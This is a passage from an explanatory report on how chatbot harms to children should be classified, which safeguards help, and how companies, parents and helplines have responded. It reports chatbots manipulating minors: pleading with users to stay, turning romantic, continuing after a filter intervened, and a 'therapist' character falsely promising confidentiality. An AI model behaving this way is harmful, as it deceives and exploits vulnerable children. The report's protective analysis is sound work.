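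Existing studies suggest what a good result would be. When a second parent reassessed some of the replies in *CAREBench*, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, for a kappa of 0.525. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two people independently coded reports of AI incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. By the usual convention, an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest where the boundaries between categories were in dispute, and the boundary between content and contact would probably be another such case.

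That study also shows why the workers would need transcripts. Using public reports, Jiao and colleagues could not assign a type of harm to the individual child in 112 of the 1,331 incidents. News stories often describe the worst message and leave out how the conversation reached it. If both groups worked from such stories, neither could tell who had begun, and the revised scheme would appear worse than it is.

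High agreement doesn't make a classification useful. If a rule put every incident involving a chatbot under content, the workers would agree perfectly but learn nothing about how the incidents differed. The researchers should therefore add a second stage. They could give child-protection specialists only the labels from one scheme or the other, ask what help each child needs, and compare their answers with those of specialists who had read the full transcripts. If the revised labels led to better decisions, a small loss of agreement would be acceptable. If they made no difference, helplines would have little reason to retrain their staff.

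## What reclassification would change in mitigation

Retraining helpline staff to use new labels is worthwhile only if the labels change how someone protects children. On the content view, a company should stop its chatbot from producing certain replies. On the participant view, it should change how the chatbot treats the user, for instance by not letting it plead with a child to stay. On the product view, regulators should change what the company gains from long conversations, or keep the product away from children.

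Some of the proposed safeguards come from two American interview studies. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people, five of them in a pilot. In the main study, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology read excerpts from Character.AI chats donated by 11 young people. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed simulated exchanges to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Both studies record what adults want from a chatbot, which is not evidence that the safeguards would work.

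| View | Safeguard | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Filters and refusals | Software blocks or replaces replies that break a rule | They stop some explicit messages, but in ParentsTogether Action's test a bot kept pressing "Olivia" after the filter stepped in |
| Content | Age ratings | Children can open only characters rated for their age | A proposal from the interviews by Yu and colleagues |
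| Participant | No unprompted messages or pleas to stay | The child decides when to talk and when to stop | Adults left sooner after a plain goodbye in De Freitas's experiment |
| Participant | No romantic personas | The child has less reason to treat the chatbot as a partner | Indirect: adults became less attached to Kirk's colder models |
| Participant | Limits on memory | The chatbot cannot build on what the child confided earlier | Weak: memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk's trial |
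| Participant | Reminders that it is an AI | The child does not mistake it for a person | Mixed: many children who confide in chatbots already know |
| Participant | Breaks | A pause interrupts long sessions | Indirect: heavier users in Fang's trial ended up lonelier, but heavy use may not be the cause |
| Participant | Handover to a human in a crisis | Someone who can act takes over | Sixteen of the 24 parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to refer children to family or other support |
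| Participant | A way to report the bot's behaviour | The company learns of patterns that filters miss | KORA found that most apps it tested gave children no real way to report abuse to an authority |
| Product | Different engagement targets | The company stops rewarding longer chats | Suggestive: Flourish, a public benefit corporation's app, used no manipulative goodbyes |
| Product | Removing features for minors | Children cannot use the riskiest part of the service | Character.AI did this in 2025; the evidence of effects is anecdotal |
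| Product | Independent audit | Outsiders find faults that the company missed or ignored | KORA's conversations exposed failures that an app's settings did not reveal |

Most of the evidence for the participant safeguards comes from adults, and it measures attachment or time spent, not harm. The safeguard with the most direct experimental support, a plain goodbye, has a small effect. In De Freitas's experiment, people who got one left 82 seconds sooner than those whose chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them. If that happened every night, which the experiment did not test, a child who chats for two hours a night would spend about 41 minutes less a month, out of 60 hours.

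### A lonely 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old called Jonas changes schools, makes no friends and starts talking to a companion chatbot every night from ten until midnight. In the first month, it sends kind messages and asks about his day. In the second, it tells him it loves him. By the third, he has stopped answering an old friend's messages, and one night he types that nobody would notice if he weren't around.

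A content filter would flag nothing in the first month. It would catch the declaration of love only if the company had a rule against romance with minors. In the third month the worrying words are Jonas's own, so a filter that checked only the chatbot's side would allow a reply such as "I'd notice". A filter that checked both sides could detect a possible suicidal thought and show him a helpline number. That might be the most important intervention of the three months, and it wouldn't require the company to decide what a chatbot is.

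An age rating might have kept Jonas away from a character designed as a girlfriend, but it would not have helped if he had chosen a friendly classmate character that later turned romantic. One participant in the study by Yu and colleagues noticed this problem in a character that claimed to be 14 but talked like an adult groomer.

The participant safeguards would take effect earlier. A ban on romance would prevent the second month's messages, and a timer would register two hours a night from the first week. A ban on unprompted messages would keep the chatbot from drawing Jonas back during the day. A limit on memory could do harm, because a chatbot that remembered the old friend could encourage Jonas to write back. These measures also wouldn't address why he uses the app. If it locks him out at eleven, he still has no friends at school, and he can open another app.

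Removing companions for under-18s would prevent the whole sequence if the company knew he was 14. If he entered a false date of birth, he would get the adult version and perhaps none of the protections for teenagers. An audit would probably come too late for him, though it could protect later users if it showed that the company's friendly characters tend to become romantic.

### What companies have done

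Character.AI has gone furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks, and introduced a system for estimating users' ages. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

The company's explanation bears on how to classify chatbots because it suggests that the company saw harms beyond bad content. It cited questions about the content teenagers might encounter, and also about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". However, Futurism points out that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits against the company. The company may have been responding to legal risk as much as to evidence about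 children.

Character.AI replaced chat for teenagers with Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual experiences in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. Stories is closer to an interactive book than to a conversation, so the change in effect moved younger users from something like contact to something more like content.

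Teenagers on the app's Reddit forum had mixed feelings about the ban. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one who was angry but hoped that "my addiction might be over finally", and another who was disappointed but thought the decision was right. These comments suggest that some users wanted help to stop, but they came from people who cared enough to post about when the ban began. They cannot show whether anyone later slept better or saw more of their friends. The ban started in the United States and then spread to other countries, so if the gap was long enough, researchers could compare teenagers who lost the chats earlier and later.

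Character.AI added other measures during 2026. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* mentions support for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users. eSafety describes a tool that gives parents reports on a child's activity and time on the app. The company had also promised to fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, which MLex (2025) says would work on safety in AI entertainment.

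Less than a year after that promise, the company was bankrupt. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it announced a court-supervised sale in October and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, its brand and its AI models. The company expects the platform to keep running. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a court hearing is due in December. The ban for under-18s was the company's own decision, so families will need to know whether the new owner intends to keep it.

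OpenAI has kept teenagers on ChatGPT but added protections for them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026), quoting the broadcaster CTV, reports that in August 2026 the company launched a version for ages 13 to 17 with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm, and romantic or sexual chats. Most of these protections are defined by topic, as in a content policy, although a rule against romance also limits the role a chatbot can play. Feedbagel's news digest *Character.AI Implements Age Restrictions, Banning Users Under 18 from AI Character Chats* also lists OpenAI's introduction of age prediction, which estimates which users are teenagers so that ChatGPT can apply its teen safeguards.

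OpenAI also lets parents link their accounts to a child's and promises to alert them to some behaviour. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often alerts fail, but the result is a good reason for parents not to treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

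Meta's starting point was worse. Yu and colleagues cite a Reuters investigation from August 2025, which found that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its AI to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. A year later, Meta agreed to sweeping changes to protect children on its platforms, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*. For a teenager like Jonas, it matters most how far such changes apply to the AI characters on those platforms, because limits on feeds or on messages from strangers would not affect his nightly conversations.

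### How much parents should see

Yu and colleagues interviewed parents and experts about the same kinds of conversation. Parents tended to react to single events, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. This is close to the difference between scoring single replies and scoring whole conversations, although nobody in the study was discussing taxonomies.

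Although the experts worried about patterns, which are harder to see, they wanted less monitoring than many parents did. Most would involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and would otherwise have the chatbot suggest a helpline or a trusted adult. One expert said that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for their parents. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted alerts about even the most minor conversations.

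Both groups wanted alerts to come with context and advice on how to talk to the child, and neither favoured sending parents raw transcripts without explanation. Twelve participants thought romantic chats could be acceptable for some teenagers if the content suited their age, while six thought them unacceptable for anyone under 18. Supporters compared light romance with a chatbot to fan fiction or teenage novels, and thought it might let a shy teenager practise. Nearly everyone considered sexually explicit chat with minors unacceptable.

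Participants also disliked flat refusals, which they thought would frustrate teenagers or make them curious. One suggested that a character in a romantic scene should remember his honour and leave the room, which would end the scene without breaking the story. This "soft stop" is a clever way to enforce a content rule, but it is less attractive if the AI is treated as a participant, because it keeps the child immersed in the relationship. Another proposal, a neutral "lobby" character that checks on the child when a timed chat ends, would interrupt the relationship as well as the scene.

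Of the 24 parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study, 20 wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries; some wanted more than one. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts. Only three wanted the chatbot to remind children that it was not human, although lawmakers in New York and California have made such reminders a central requirement.

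Existing controls are much cruder. Driscoll and colleagues describe tools from Google, Apple and Microsoft that mostly let parents decide whether a child can use a chatbot at all. The parents in their study wanted to shape the chatbot's replies. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 19 wanted it to correct the child's thinking, for instance by explaining that a door might be locked for a reason.

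Parents did not treat every emotional exchange as an emergency. In one scenario, a child tells the chatbot "I love you" and gets a warm reply. One parent said a weekly summary of topics would be enough. A parent might feel differently on learning that the child had said it every night for three months, but each scenario contained only one message and one reply. In a pilot with four other parents, longer dialogues had raised similar concerns and taken three to five times as long to review. That was a sensible reason to keep the scenarios short, but the study therefore provides little evidence of what parents want when harm builds slowly.

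Neither study interviewed children about these safeguards. In the first study, a relevant degree was enough to qualify as an expert, and four of the 13 experts completed only part of the interview. The disagreement is believable because it fits each group's responsibilities, but the numbers cannot show how common either opinion is among parents or psychologists.

An alert reserved for crises would not reach Jonas's parents until the third month. An alert for every sensitive topic might reach them in the second, but could also report things he had good reason to keep private. A weekly note that he was chatting for two hours a night would have warned them in the first month without revealing anything he wrote. One participant in the study by Yu and colleagues thought that spending several hours a day with a companion could interfere with school, family and hobbies.

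### What the safeguards cost

A ban takes away good conversations as well as bad ones. Participants in the same study thought a chatbot could help young people who had nobody to trust, or who feared a friend would repeat what they said. Some described it as an interactive diary in which a teenager could find words for a feeling. These are adults' expectations rather than measured benefits, but a child with few people to confide in may lose more from a ban than a child with several close friends.

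The loss can also hurt in itself. The World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children* says that changes to a model have sometimes made people feel as if they had lost a friend. Character.AI gradually lowered its time limit for teenagers, which gave them a few weeks to adjust and seems kinder than cutting them off overnight. A company could go further and help them find someone else to talk to before the chats end.

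Monitoring creates a different problem, because an alert meant to protect a child could expose her to punishment at home. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she thinks she is gay, and the app alerts her parents because sexuality is on its list of sensitive topics. Yu and colleagues found that some parents would object to replies on this subject that experts considered supportive. They propose letting each family adjust the settings, but that gives the most control to the parents a child like her may be afraid to tell.

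The records can also outlast a company's reason for collecting them. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bankruptcy sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Such scores may help a company find people in danger, but a buyer could use them to identify the most vulnerable users. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, objecting that the initial agreement put no meaningful limits on how the buyer could use or resell the data.

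Children may not have known that their chatbot conversations could be sold. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A content rule against false promises could have blocked that sentence, but it would not have protected the conversation from a sale, which falls under the contract category and privacy law.

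Age checks have costs for adults too. A self-declared birthday is easy to fake, as Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says of Character.AI. Estimating age from behaviour is harder to evade but will make mistakes. Suppose software checks 21 million accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors, and that it recognises 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The results would be:

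- 1,890,000 minors correctly flagged
- 210,000 minors missed
- 945,000 adults wrongly flagged

A third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults, who might then have to show identification or lose access. The error rates are invented, but whenever most users are adults, even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

The errors might also be more common among the children who most need protection. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company estimated age partly from the characters a user chose. A 14-year-old who seeks out adult romantic characters might therefore look like an adult, while one who talks to a cartoon hero would be fairly easy to recognise as a child. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports similar doubts about the age checks, though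 child-safety advocates praised the ban.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human seem easier to implement, but it is unclear how much they help. Children like Marika, who confided in something "not alive", would learn nothing new from them. Kim's experiment could not separate the effect of such a reminder from that of a colder tone. Under New York's three-hour rule, Jonas, who stops after two hours, would see only the reminder at the start.

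The timing of a notice that the chatbot is an AI could matter more than its frequency. A notice on the opening screen is easy to ignore, but the same notice just after Jonas has written that nobody would notice his absence might confirm his fear that he has been talking to no one. A safer message would tell him how to reach a person right away and explain that the reason to do so is that the chatbot is an AI.

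### Who handles a report

Helplines give different advice for content and contact cases. In the good-practice guide by Stoilova and colleagues, the content cases mostly lead to education and support. A teacher in Malta called about a nine-year-old who had found pornography on a school tablet. The helpline referred the teacher to the department responsible for the school's filters and held a session with the whole class, without having to look for an offender.

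A good counsellor can still see a wider problem when a case is labelled as content. A Greek mother was worried about what her isolated 15-year-old daughter was viewing online, including material on spirits and sacrifices, and asked how to spy on the girl's phone. The counsellor advised against it, because the girl might hide more, and suggested family sessions with a psychologist and ways to help her meet people offline. Jonas's parents could use the same advice. However, the guide's cases were chosen as models of good practice, and a busier helpline might have addressed only the material on spirits.

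In contact cases, counsellors treat the other party as someone who may have committed a crime. The guide's examples are about sexual blackmail. Only some of the advice transfers well to a chatbot.

| Advice in a contact case | When the other party is a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Save the messages | Still useful, because they show how the conversation developed |
| Block and report the account | Ends one chat, but the child may find the same character again |
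| Say that you are going to the police | Has no deterrent effect on a model, which may continue the role-play |
| Contact the police or a hotline | Useful if a person was involved or the material is illegal; otherwise they may be unable to act |
| Find a trusted adult or psychological help | As useful as it is after contact with a person |

R's mother followed the contact route when she went to the police, who had no offender to pursue. If helplines start to classify chatbot conversations as contact, they will need somewhere other than the police to send such families. A consumer protection or online safety regulator would often be more suitable, if the law gives it power over the app. Staff should still ask whether a human might have been involved, since an offender can use a model to write messages.

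Helplines may have more freedom to make this change than the 2021 definition suggests. The 2023 guide shortens the definition of contact risk to "potentially harmful CONTACT" that a child experiences or is targeted by, without mentioning an adult. In two of its three contact cases, it notes that the blackmailer may have been another child. Practitioners therefore already treat some cases as contact without knowing whether an adult was involved.

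A chatbot case may need both support for the user and a complaint about the product. If Jonas called a helpline, a counsellor could treat the three months of messages as contact, ask how they developed and help him find people to talk to. The complaint about a character that tells 14-year-olds it loves them would go separately to the company and a regulator, with the transcript attached only if Jonas agreed.
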